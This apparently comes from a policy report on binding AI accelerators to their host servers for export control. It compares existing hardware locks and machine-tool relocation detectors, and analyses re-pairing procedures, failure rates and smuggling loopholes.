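PSB makes a locked processor reject the wrong motherboard, but it does not stop a motherboard from accepting an unlocked processor. *But can it run coreboot* (2024), a slide deck from the firmware company 3mdeb, notes that someone can run unapproved firmware on a desktop with a removable processor by replacing the processor.

Lenovo's servers can at least detect an unlocked processor when PSB is on. The server logs a warning, and Lenovo advises the owner to put the original processor back, according to *FQXSFPU4073G*, an entry in Lenovo's list of server messages. Lenovo's *Processor and heat sink replacement (trained technicians only)* instructs technicians to check the server's fuse setting before replacing a processor and make sure that the new one matches it.

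Intel's equivalent, Boot Guard, keeps its fuses in a chip on the motherboard instead of in the processor, so a buyer can move an Intel processor between motherboards from different makers. This is better for resale and just as useful against malicious firmware, but it would not stop a stolen processor from working in another machine.

### How Cisco's boards reject chips

Cisco (2023) describes Chip Guard, a feature of its Nexus 9000 switches, which carry traffic between servers in data centers. Chip Guard is designed to detect counterfeit or tampered components, such as a processor that someone replaced while the switch was being shipped to the customer.

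Each switch has a tamper-resistant security chip, the Trust Anchor module. At the factory, Cisco records the type and unique ID (usually a serial number) of the main processor, the specialised networking chips and certain other components on the board, and stores this list in the module. Each time the switch starts, its firmware looks for the same components and sends their current IDs to the module. The operating system then triggers a comparison of the two lists, and startup halts if they differ.

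Cisco also uses Chip Guard in its NCS 500 routers, which telephone and internet companies often install at remote sites. If a component does not match, the router fails to start and can alert the operator, through its monitoring tools, that someone may have altered the hardware.

Chip Guard is much more specific than AMD's lock. It checks for particular individual components, so even a genuine one from an identical switch would fail the check. But the board does the checking, as an iPhone does with its screen and cameras. Cisco describes nothing in a Nexus switch's networking chip that would stop the chip from working on a board without Chip Guard.

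With only this protection, a server might refuse to start after its owner replaced a stolen accelerator, while the stolen one ran as usual in the thief's server.

The check also depends on each component reporting its own ID correctly. Cisco's white paper does not describe the components signing a random number, so a counterfeit that reported the right serial number might pass.

According to SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* (2019), Cisco listed 133 products with a flaw that could let attackers disable the trust module. Cisco issued patches, but the researchers who found the flaw said a complete fix would require replacing a chip.

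### Inventories that only report a swap

Dell uses a less strict system for its servers, called Secured Component Verification. During assembly, the factory creates a certificate that lists the unique IDs of the server's components. Dell signs the certificate and stores it in the server's management controller. When the server arrives, the customer runs an application that compares the certificate with the installed parts.

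The application reports differences but does not lock anything. It is meant to let the customer check whether anyone changed the server between the factory and the data center, and the customer decides what to do about a mismatch. This suits a buyer who wants to detect tampering, but a smuggler would not run the application or would ignore the result.

The version for Dell's PCs can often flag harmless changes. Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* warns that any change to an internal component, including extra memory or a new drive, causes an exception, and that the system does not support component changes. The result goes into the Windows event log, and Dell's *What is Secured Component Verification on Cloud and on Device* lists a failed verification as "Informational", the same level as a successful one. Users would not tolerate a binding scheme that stopped the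 machine after every such exception, so it would have to cover only the accelerator and the part that identifies its host.

Dell's certificate is still a useful precedent. It is a signed statement of which parts belong together, made while they are all at the factory, so it is close to the pairing record that binding would need.

Dell's management controller can also use the SPDM standard to authenticate some components cryptographically while the server is in use. It checks the identity certificates of parts such as storage controllers and network cards, and alerts the user if a part fails the check. This would catch a part that had only copied a serial number, but again the host checks the part, not the other way around.

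### Drives and licences tied to a server

Some Dell storage drives do not work normally when moved to another server. They encrypt their contents, and the password that unlocks them is tied to the original server and its storage controller, so someone who moves a drive cannot read its data. The lock does less to stop a thief who wants the drive rather than the data, because erasing the drive normally makes it usable again.

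Dell can also keep the unlocking keys on a separate machine in the data center. If the server starts up where it cannot reach that machine, the storage controller stays locked. Unlike PSB, this lock can work even when someone moves a server with all its original parts. But it protects only the data, and the new owner could install other drives.

Software licences can also be tied to a particular device, but there is less public detail on how servers enforce this. Cisco recommends storing licences in its Trust Anchor module. The module also contains a certificate with the device's serial number, so a licence tied to that number could be difficult to copy to another device. Such a licence would usually control a software feature rather than the hardware.

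| System | What does the checking | What it expects | What happens on a mismatch | Whether anyone can undo the tie | Whether a removed part works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Platform Secure Boot | The processor | Firmware signed with one maker's or customer's key | The main cores stay off | No, because the fuses are permanent | Only in compatible machines with the same key |
| Cisco Chip Guard | The board and its software | The individual components recorded at the factory | The switch or router does not start | Cisco describes no way for a customer to change the list | Yes, on a board that does not check |
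| Dell Secured Component Verification | An application that the customer runs | The individual components recorded at the factory | The customer gets a report | There is no lock to undo | Yes |
| Dell's encrypted drives | The drive | A password tied to the original server and controller | The data stays unreadable | Yes, with the password or by erasing the drive | Normally yes, after erasure |

Binding an accelerator to one host would mean enforcing the restriction inside the part, as AMD does, and recognizing individual components, as Cisco does. None of these products does both. Binding would also need a secure way to approve a new host after a repair, which neither AMD's fuses nor Cisco's factory list provides.

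## What do machine tools that lock when moved show about export control?

Several Japanese machine tool makers fit a lock specifically to keep restricted equipment away from barred users. This makes it the closest precedent for governed chips, since phone and server makers designed their locks against theft and tampering. The machine tool lock detects movement rather than tying one part to another. Once someone has moved the machine, the lock stops it from running until the maker issues a code.

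### Why governments restrict machine tools

A machine tool cuts or shapes metal, and the more precise ones follow a computer program (computer numerical control, or CNC). Carmakers use them, but the same kind of machine could make parts for uranium centrifuges and ballistic missiles, and potentially shape the fissile material for a simple nuclear bomb, according to King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015). Japanese companies therefore need a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export controlled models.

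Many buyers get an export licence. Japan exported 499 five-axis machines, which can cut a part from many angles, to China in 2022, according to *2023年12月11日テレビ東京「日経ニュース プラス９」の内容について* (2023), the German-Japanese toolmaker DMG Mori's reply to a television programme. Any of those buyers could later sell a machine to someone who would never have got a licence.

Two scandals put pressure on the industry. In late 2003 and early 2004, international inspectors in Libya found a precision measuring device made by the Japanese company Mitutoyo in a former nuclear weapons facility, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. In June 2007, a court gave four former Mitutoyo executives suspended sentences (Toki and Lieggi, 2008) and fined the company ¥45 million (about $350,000), and the government restricted its exports for three years. In July 2008, police raided the toolmaker Horkos.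 King's College London reports that Horkos had exported around 650 machines without licences since 2000, and that its staff had labelled them as less capable models.

A relocation lock would probably have done little in either case, because the companies' own staff broke the rules. Staff who falsify export papers could also hand out an unlock code. The lock is better suited to stopping resale by a customer. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* gives an example in which a dealer acting for a client in Iran offers an honest factory owner 25% above the price of a new machine, no questions asked.

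### How the lock works

In 2001, Citizen began fitting motion detectors to machines for Asian countries, and in April 2007 it made them standard on all its new machines (Vernyi, in *Machine Tools as WMDs*). DMG Mori's Japanese factories started fitting them in 2006. In December 2007, Yamazaki Mazak announced that every new machine it made would have one (IndustryWeek, *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance*, 2007).

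A Mazak patent application, Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues (2008), in *Displacement Detector and Machine Having Displacement Detector*, describes one design in detail:

1. When the machine loses mains power, a rechargeable battery starts the detector.
2. A gyro sensor measures how far the machine turns. The detector keeps a running total of the angle and remembers its highest and lowest values.
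3. If the difference between those two values exceeds a set limit, the detector records that the machine has moved, then switches itself off to save the battery.
4. When someone turns the machine on again, its controller asks the detector for that record. If the machine has moved, the controller shows a warning and restricts operation.
5. The restriction ends when someone enters the right password or turns a key.

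The detector uses the difference between the largest and smallest angles because the final angle can be misleading. If movers turn a machine 90 degrees to get it through a door and then turn it back, the final angle is zero but the difference is 90 degrees.

An earlier Japanese design sensed only vibration, and Mizukado and colleagues explain that it could not easily distinguish a move from an earthquake or the machine's own cutting. Mazak's design uses a gyro to detect turning, because a machine hardly ever turns on a factory floor but turns at every corner on a lorry. In a second version, a vibration sensor wakes the gyro only when something shakes the unplugged machine, so the battery lasts longer.

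Mazak's passcode changes with each move, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. DMG Mori's *Export Control* describes an additional satellite-positioning (GPS) check. Before anyone unlocks a machine, authorised staff register the coordinates of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee takes a new reading on site, and the machine stays locked unless that reading matches the registered coordinates.

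METI supported the locks by relaxing some paperwork. Under its *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), customers with a locked machine no longer had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving it within the same country, provided its owner and user stayed the same. In exchange, the maker had to guarantee that the lock would detect any move to another floor or building. The maker also had to keep the password and get the exporter's agreement before releasing it.

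### What owners have to put up with

An owner who moves a Mazak machine across a plant has to stop production and wait for a code, though Vernyi thought such a move would be "no big deal". Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a man who owned a high-end Mori Seiki milling machine outright but found that any move would shut it down until the manufacturer unlocked it.

The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) lists other occasions for contacting the supplier, including bankruptcy, a merger, scrapping the machine and moving it to escape a natural disaster. If the supplier can't be reached, the user should try the manufacturer, but this won't work if the manufacturer has also gone out of business.

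The same notice shows a warning plate for machines that lock when they vibrate excessively as well as when they are moved, so an earthquake could presumably lock a machine that nobody has moved. There do not seem to be published figures on how often false alarms happen.

Dealers had complaints too. In March 2014, METI made the lock a condition for exporting controlled machines to dealers' stock in many countries, because customers kept breaking their written promises about resale and relocation. The final buyer of a stock machine is still unknown when it is exported. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), an industry group asked for an exemption for seven Asian countries. Its members said that the device made small lathes too expensive to compete, and that companies without local service staff had to send someone from Japan to enter the password. They also thought it unfair to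 burden honest dealers because of dishonest ones. But the lock did make stock sales to China and India possible.

Some customers refuse the device, and DMG Mori does not deliver machines to them. The company reports that this policy cost it about ¥8 billion (roughly $57 million) in cancelled orders in the 2023 financial year (DMG Mori, 2024). Some of those buyers may have planned to divert the machines, while others may have worried about resale value or disliked depending on the maker.

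### Evidence on whether the locks stop diversion

No one seems to have measured how much the locks reduce diversion, but they do trip in practice. JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021) asked METI not to count an unauthorised move as a breach of the customer's promise if the lock had stopped the machine from cutting. Exporters would prove this with photographs of the machine, its serial number and the locked control panel. The two groups acknowledged that machine tools accounted for almost all such breaches, but did not say how many of the machines had locked.

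The best-documented failures involve machines without relocation detectors. In November 2023, Nikkei reported that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory was using a machine apparently made by DMG Mori's German subsidiary. DMG Mori's response, *日本経済新聞の掲載記事について* (2023), suggests that the machine dated from around 2010 or 2011 and that someone resold it illegally after a lawful export. The German factories did not fit relocation detectors at that time, and DMG Mori extended them to all its factories only in 2023.

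Russia's purchases are on a larger scale. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) traces machine tools that reached Russian military suppliers through companies in China, Hong Kong and Turkey after the 2022 invasion. Some were second-hand, from South Korean resellers. C4ADS infers from the continuing trade in used machines that many manufacturers sell their machines without locks. This is plausible, but buyers could also have obtained unlock codes or bypassed the locks.

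A case involving the Japanese company Tsugami is harder to interpret. In 2025, METI found that more than 300 of its machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and investigators had traced about 30 to Russia (Prots, 2025, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*). Nobody could disable them remotely. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) puts Russia's 2024 imports of Tsugami lathes and parts at more than $62 million, up from $2–3 million a year in 2020 and 2021. Neither account mentions relocation detectors, so the case does not show whether one would have failed.

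Almost all of those lathes were unused. A lock that activates only after the first installation would not stop a new machine from being used in Russia. Mazak and DMG Mori also require a code for the first installation, so a smuggler would need the maker's help to start even a new machine.

Most of the machines already in Russian weapons plants would not have triggered a relocation lock. According to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 plants, and about 80% of them probably arrived before the full-scale invasion. A machine that stays where its maker installed it keeps working, even if its owner later becomes a barred user.

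Owners may also be able to defeat a lock by replacing the electronics that enforce it. Steblivskyi and Liemienov's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* describes documents in which companies in the Russian arms group Almaz-Antey plan to replace the control systems of Western machine tools. The stated aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but a new controller might also run the machine without checking the motion detector. This would be harder with an accelerator if the check were built into the chip, because the owner could not replace the checking circuit without also replacing the processor.

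DMG Mori's machines could provide a rough test of the locks, because from 2006 to 2023 its Japanese machines had them and its German ones did not. A researcher could take machines that the company first sold in, say, Turkey or South Korea, and compare the share of each group that later appeared in Russia. The comparison would have to adjust for differences in models and customers, but it would be better evidence than the current collection of individual cases.

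### A motion sensor in an AI server

Binding doesn't stop someone from moving a complete server, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme, but a motion sensor could respond to such a move. A smuggler could easily avoid a sensor in the server by removing the accelerators and installing them in another server, unless they were bound to the original one.

The two could share one check. Besides the random number *n* and the pairing record *R*, the host could sign a movement flag *f*, which is 0 until the sensor detects a move and 1 afterwards:

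*s* = Sign(*h*, (*n*, *R*, *f*)).

The accelerator would unlock only if *f* is 0, and the host would reset the flag only after receiving a fresh message signed by the authority. The sensor and the host's private key should be in the same sealed package. Otherwise, a smuggler could disconnect the sensor and feed the host false readings.

The sensor would have to work while the server is unplugged. A typical coin battery holds about 220 milliamp-hours, so a gyro that draws 1 milliamp would empty it in about nine days. A simple motion switch that draws 5 microamps could run on the same battery for about five years and wake the gyro when it detects motion, much like Mazak's second version. The host would also have to treat a dead or missing battery as a move, or a smuggler could take the battery out. But then an honest owner who left servers in storage until the battery died would find them locked.

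Servers travel a long way before their first lawful use, so they should stay locked until someone activates them on site. DMG Mori's procedure would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme more difficult, because a visiting employee could not have activated a dummy server, and moving a real one afterwards would have locked it again. The visits might also cost less per machine than they do for toolmakers, because one visit could cover many servers. The $510 million of equipment that allegedly left in three weeks would be about 2,250 servers at the price in the Thai case described earlier (about $227,000 each), and they could fit in a single data center. However, the visitor would have to be honest, unlike the allegedly friendly auditor in the Supermicro case.

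GPS would work poorly inside many data centers because walls and metal roofs weaken the signal, and a smuggler can fake the signal with a transmitter. Another option is to check location over a network, which would not require a visit.

Ordinary maintenance would also set off some locks, since a technician who carries a server to a workbench would turn it. Sliding the server straight out of its rack would not turn it. An earthquake is a bigger concern, since it could lock every server in a building at once if the sensor responded to shaking alone. A data center could then have thousands of servers to unlock, whereas a toolmaker's customer might have only a few machines.

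The lock also depends on the manufacturer being willing to refuse its own customers. Tsugami made more than 60% of its 2023 sales in China, according to StateWatch, so strict enforcement there could be expensive. Even a cautious manufacturer may have trouble investigating a suspicious request, though it can withhold a code without the local government's cooperation. In a case described by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), controlled machine tools went from a Chinese company to North Korea, and China refused to cooperate with a European criminal investigation.

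Japanese toolmakers complained that they already had heavier obligations than their Western competitors, who could sell similar machines without a device that locks them when moved. The United States could apply one rule to both Nvidia and AMD, so neither would lose sales to the other by fitting a lock, though they could still lose customers to Chinese chipmakers.

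## How would failed chips and boards be replaced?

Parts in a large AI cluster fail every day. If accelerators are bound to their hosts, someone who installs a new part must also get the accelerator authorised to run in its new host. This is called *re-pairing*. Many faults would not require it, because a restart or reset fixes them and leaves the same chip in the same host.

### How often parts fail

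Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 is still the usual reference for failures in large training runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and GPU memory failures caused another 72.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, followed by PCIe devices, including storage drives and GPUs, at 18%. Faulty GPU computation caused 7.4%, and network switches and cables 5.3%. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

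Network links add to the total, but probably by less than some estimates suggest. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average. Alibaba's links last much longer. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057% of them fail each month, which would be about two failures a day among 100,000 links. Replacing a cable would not require re-pairing, because the cable does not hold the host's key.

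### Restarts, resets and new parts

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. A restart can be enough when, for example, a memory error crashes one process but leaves the rest of the GPU's memory usable. According to figures the paper cites, a restart was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but for 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

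Resetting the GPU or rebooting the server fixes some failures. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. Ten of them produced Nvidia error codes, and for all ten Nvidia recommended restarting the job, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

Some faults recur until someone replaces the part. GPU memory has spare rows that can take over from faulty ones, but the spares eventually run out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, replace GPUs that repeatedly report this problem. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have had faults are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

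These studies mostly count interruptions, so the rate at which operators replace accelerators is uncertain. If each of Meta's 220 GPU and memory faults had required a new GPU, the yearly replacement rate would have been

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%.

Many of those GPUs presumably recovered, so 9% may be too high for that cluster, but other figures are higher. GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average, and *GATE* (2025) converts this to a failure rate of about 30% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failure rates were 2–5% a month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

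Nvidia's warranty payments rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025, according to TweakTown. But these figures cover all of Nvidia's products and do not show how many chips failed.

### Which unit technicians swap

The part that fails is often smaller than the part that a technician replaces.

| System | What the technician replaces | What happens to healthy chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dell server with H100s | One GPU with its heatsink, as a single module | The other seven stay in place |
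| Dell server with A100s, after a baseboard failure | The baseboard, which arrives with eight new GPUs | They leave with the old baseboard |
| Lenovo server with B200s, after a baseboard failure | The baseboard | The technician unscrews all eight, which can then go onto the new baseboard |
| Lenovo GB300 NVL72 rack | A compute tray with four GPUs | Up to three healthy GPUs leave with the failed one |

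Lenovo's service guide for the NVL72 has no procedure for replacing a single GPU. Under Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* instructions, the technician slides the tray out, drains its coolant and fills it with nitrogen. The customer removes the storage drives before the tray is sent back in a bag with a tamper label.

If the replacement unit contains both the accelerators and the part that identifies their host, the manufacturer can pair them at the factory. An operator could then swap a bound tray without requesting a new record. But if the chips are bound to the rack instead, all four chips in the new tray need records for that rack.

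### Re-pairings per day

If an operator has *N* accelerators and replaces a share *r* of them each year, the average number of re-pairings per day is

*N* × *r* / 365.

At an illustrative annual failure rate of 9%, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 100,000 × 0.09 / 365 ≈ 25 replacements a day. At 3% it needs about 8, and at Titan's 30% about 82. If the chips are bound to their rack and every failure means replacing a four-GPU tray, 25 failures a day require about 100 new binding records.

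If 1% of the cluster's 12,500 baseboards also fail each year, about one fails every three days. Each failure leaves eight healthy chips that need re-pairing, which adds an average of about three re-pairings a day.

### Replacing a dead chip

There does not seem to be a published re-pairing procedure for AI accelerators. The steps below are an inference from the start-up protocol described earlier, in which an authority signs a record (*C*, *H*, *v*) that names the chip, its host and a version number. Suppose chip *C* dies and the operator has a spare, *C*₂:

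1. **Report.** The operator sends the authority the public keys of *C*, *H* and *C*₂, along with the error log. If the dead chip's root of trust still works, it signs the log.
2. **Authorisation.** The authority checks that its register lists *C* with *H*, and that *C*₂ is genuine, belongs to this operator and has no other host.
3. **New record.** *C*₂ and *H* each sign a random number from the authority, which then signs the record (*C*₂, *H*, 1). If the spare has had a host before, the version number has to be higher than its last one. The technician loads the record into the host, and the spare unlocks.
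4. **Cancellation.** The authority marks *C* as retired and sends the host a signed list of its eight current chips. From then on, the host refuses to answer *C*.
5. **Return or destruction.** The operator returns *C* or proves that it can never run again.

The fourth step requires a version counter in the host, which the basic protocol lacks. The protocol's counter is inside the accelerator, and a dead accelerator cannot receive a higher number. If it turned out to work after all, it would still accept the old record. The host's own counter would prevent anyone from replacing the new list of chips with an older one.

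A failed chip may still be able to prove that it has been retired, because its security processor often runs separately from the circuits that do the AI work. The authority could send it a signed command to burn a "retired" fuse, and the chip would confirm this with its own signature before going to a local recycler. A chip that doesn't respond should go back to the manufacturer, because a smuggler could make a working chip look dead by damaging a replaceable part of its module. A photograph of the serial number would be poor evidence, given the alleged label swapping in the Supermicro case.

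### Replacing a dead board

When the board fails, the accelerators are undamaged but their host can no longer respond to them. The operator reports the failed host *H*, the new host *H*₂ and the eight chips. The chips can still sign messages while locked to prove that they are present. The authority checks that all eight belonged to *H*, then signs eight new records, one for each chip, that name *H*₂ and have higher version numbers than the old records.

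Cancelling the old pairings is easier in this case, because each chip's counter makes the chip reject *H* once it accepts the new record. But the authority should ask each chip for a signed confirmation that it has accepted the record, since an operator could obtain the new records and not load them. If *H* had not really failed, the chips would then keep working in it, and the operator could move them to *H*₂ at any time.

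The signatures take seconds, but the physical work can take hours or days. In *SIGMA*, a training system that ran on about 2,000 accelerators in 2025, the monthly average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 56 hours to 5. *SIGMA* (2025) identifies the schedule of the outside company that services the accelerators as the main bottleneck. An authorisation that arrives within an hour would therefore add little delay, and the operator could request it while the technician is on the way.

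A slower authority would not necessarily cost much either. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) assumes that an H100 costs $1.42 an hour to own and run. At that rate, if 25 chips fail each day and each failure idles an eight-GPU server for a day while the operator waits for approval, the idle time costs about $6,800 a day, or 0.2% of the daily cost of the 100,000-chip cluster. The loss would be larger if a missing chip stopped a training run, but operators already keep spare servers to prevent this.

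### Who should sign the new records

The manufacturer would be the easiest authority to set up because it already has the chips' public keys and receives failed parts. Nvidia requires customers to get a return number before sending back any part of its DGX GB200 racks, and to use only the replacements it supplies. Adding a signed pairing record to this process would be a modest change.

A manufacturer that refuses a suspicious repair request may lose a customer. It could also use its control over approvals to shut out independent repairers, though repair laws may restrict this. If it went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old model, owners of working chips could have no one to approve a repair.

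A government agency would have less commercial reason to approve a doubtful request, and it could compare the request with export licences. But it would have to run a technical service around the clock. If there were 5 million governed chips in the world, a replacement rate of 9% a year would mean about 1,230 re-pairings a day. At ten minutes of staff time each, those would fill about 26 eight-hour shifts a day. The staffing is affordable, but few export-control offices are set up to answer requests within an hour.

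Foreign customers would also worry about depending on Washington for repairs. A government could not switch off a healthy bound chip, because the chip needs no further approval to run in its own host. But the government could refuse all re-pairings during a dispute. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year and the operator could not replace any, a cluster would have about 62% of its chips left after five years. Refusing re-pairings would put slow pressure on a buyer that broke its promises, but the government's power to do so would also make honest buyers look for another supplier.

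An independent body might be more acceptable to both sides. It could keep the register, inspect destroyed parts and hear appeals. It would still rely on the manufacturer to identify genuine chips and on governments to identify barred users. Its staff might also be easier for smugglers to bribe.

Requiring signatures from any two of the three organisations would probably be better. A corrupt employee at one organisation could not then approve a diversion alone, and the system would be more reliable. If each organisation's service is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a single authority would be unavailable for about 88 hours a year, while at least two of the three would be unavailable at once for less than three hours. The chip would need all three public keys and a rule for counting signatures, which is a small addition to the start-up check.

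### Outages and sites without internet access

An outage at the authority would delay repairs but would not stop accelerators that already have a valid record. After a week, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 25 failures a day would have about 175 replacements waiting. If each kept an eight-GPU server idle, up to 1,400 GPUs would be out of use, or 1.4% of the cluster. After a month, the share would be about 6%.

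Operators that keep enough spare capacity could absorb the shorter outage. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers out of 63, or nearly 5%. Cui and colleagues estimate from Delta's record that large systems need 5–20% more GPUs than their work requires, because the average GPU server is unavailable for about seven minutes a day. But delays in re-pairing would use up some of the capacity that operators hold for ordinary failures, and a small company with one server might have no spare capacity.

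A data center without internet access could still re-pair its chips, because the accelerator can check the authority's signature without a live connection. A technician would save the request to a memory stick, take it to a connected computer and bring back the signed record. By contrast, Apple's Repair Assistant needs the phone itself to be online.

If the authority sends a random number only after it receives a request, the technician has to make a second trip with the chip's answer. The authority could instead give the site a batch of random numbers in advance, each valid for one repair within the next month. This would be slightly weaker, since someone could have a chip sign its answer and then remove it from the building before the operator files the request.

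### False failure reports as a diversion route

An operator who wants to divert chips could report failures that never happened. What it gains depends on which part it says has failed.

If an operator falsely reports a chip as dead, it gets a replacement and keeps the original. But the original still works only with host *H*, so it is useless in another server unless *H* answers its challenges remotely. The updated list in *H* also prevents this. The risk is greater under class binding, because the original would run in any of the operator's hosts, including one abroad.

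A false report of a dead board is more useful to a smuggler. The authority signs new records pairing eight healthy chips with a "replacement" board that may already be in China. The smuggler can then send the eight loose modules there, and an inspector will find the original server in its rack without its accelerators. Requiring the old board's return is a weak safeguard, because a smuggler would break a board to release eight GPUs. The authority needs evidence that the new board is at the same site, such as a delivery record from the manufacturer and visits to some sites.

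An operator might also report that a complete server or tray has failed, install the replacement and ship the original elsewhere intact. Binding would not stop the chips from working, because they would still be in their original host, and the replacement would fill the gap in the inventory. The most important safeguard against this fraud is making sure that equipment reported as failed is returned.

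Error logs provide limited evidence, because the operator controls the host's software and could fake many of them. A returned chip that passes every test is not proof of fraud either, because honest operators also remove a lot of healthy hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that deliberately removes healthy machines along with suspect ones, since stopping to find the exact fault would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Of 62 illegal-memory-access errors in ByteDance's large jobs over one month, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

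The authority could look for operators that report too many failures, but small frauds would be hard to spot. If the true failure rate is 9% a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 9,000 failures a year, and chance alone would typically change that by about 100. An operator that added 900 false reports would raise its apparent rate to 9.9%. The authority could detect this if it knew the cluster's true rate exactly, but rates differ between clusters by far more than 0.9 percentage points.

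Repeated failures in a few servers are also weak evidence of wrongdoing, and an authority that investigated every such server would mostly find bad hardware. In Lablup's records, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Meta identified 40 servers that kept causing failures despite health checks and repairs, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024).

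### Approval, spares and grace periods

Approving every swap in advance gives the authority the most control, but repairs must then wait for its approval. Failure prediction could shorten some of these waits. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that monitors GPUs at ByteDance for signs of trouble. For the failures it detected, the system typically gave 17 to 36 hours' warning, depending on the fault, and an operator could request a new record in that time. However, it detected only 42% of the cases in which a GPU ran out of spare memory rows, and 39% of its warnings about this fault were wrong. Records requested because of a warning should therefore expire if the operator does not use them.

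*Pre-approved spares* would remove the wait. The authority would sign a record for each spare in advance, allowing the chip to bind to whichever of the operator's hosts a technician first installs it in. At 25 failures a day, a month's stock is about 740 chips. The authority would approve more spares only as the operator returned failed chips, so no more than about 740 would ever be unaccounted for.

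Spare boards need a different rule, because the healthy chips have to accept a host that is not in their records. The authority could sign a statement allowing a particular spare board to replace any one of the operator's boards. The spare would then burn a fuse so that it could not replace a second board. Since one spare board could release eight accelerators from their original host, it should count as eight against any limit.

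A *grace period* would let a chip run in a new host for, say, 14 days while the operator waits for approval. This would help in an emergency, but if the grace period restarted after each move, a smuggler could keep a chip running by switching it between two servers every two weeks. Burning a fuse at the start would limit each chip to one grace period. The chip would also have to measure its own running time, since a smuggler could set the host's clock back. Even then, a dishonest operator could use the grace period on all 100,000 chips at once, which would provide as much computing as about 3,800 chips running for a year.

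Another option is an *unverified swap allowance*. The authority approves swaps immediately, without waiting for proof that the old part failed, until the number of unverified swaps reaches a limit. If the limit is 2% of 100,000 chips, at most 2,000 chips can be diverted this way. That many H100s would fill 250 servers, worth about $48 million at the $190,000 per server that Patel and Nishball report.

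| Rule | Delay for an honest operator | If the authority is offline | Most that a dishonest operator could divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each swap | Minutes to days | Repairs wait | Few chips, if the checks work |
| 740 pre-approved spares | None while stocks last | Repairs continue for about a month | 740 chips |
| One 14-day grace period per chip | None | Repaired servers run for 14 days | Every chip, but only for 14 days |
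| 2% unverified allowance | None until the operator reaches the limit | Repairs wait, unless the operator already has signed records | 2,000 chips |

How many chips an operator could divert depends on how the allowance renews. If the operator gets a fresh 2% every year, it could divert 10,000 chips in five years. If the authority restores the allowance only when it receives the failed parts, the operator could divert at most 2,000 in total. An honest operator with 25 failures a day would take about 80 days to use up the 2%, so it would rarely run out if it returned parts within a month or two.

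The limit is a percentage, so a smuggler who split one purchase among several front companies would get a smaller allowance for each and no increase in the total. But none of these caps limits how many complete servers an operator can ship.

### Replacing a chip in a fixed set

O'Gara and colleagues expect replacing broken chips to be a particular problem for fixed sets, and they leave open how to update a pod's list of permitted chips. Cryptography can solve only part of this problem, because the authority can sign a new list but cannot confirm remotely that the old chip is really broken.

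An operator could falsely report one dead chip in a pod of eight and obtain a ninth. It could then load the new list into three of the other seven original chips and leave the old list in the remaining four. The three would work with the replacement and the four with the chip reported dead, giving the operator two working groups, of four and five chips. Quorum binding with a threshold above half would make this harder, but it needs the same kind of list.

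An allowance for unverified replacements partly answers their question. The authority could update lists quickly without confirming every failure, and a 2% limit across 100,000 chips would let a dishonest operator add at most 2,000. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit the total amount of computing. If the aim is to keep each pod small, the authority should also limit unverified replacements within each pod, because an operator could otherwise use all 2,000 to enlarge or split the pods it cares about most.

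## What would binding do to resale, lending and the right to repair?

An accelerator may need re-pairing when it changes owners as well as when something breaks. Anyone who buys a loose chip will install it in a different host, and a lender who seizes chips from a bankrupt borrower will want to sell them to someone else. Binding would therefore affect what a used chip is worth. Some repair laws may also forbid binding.

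### Who buys used accelerators

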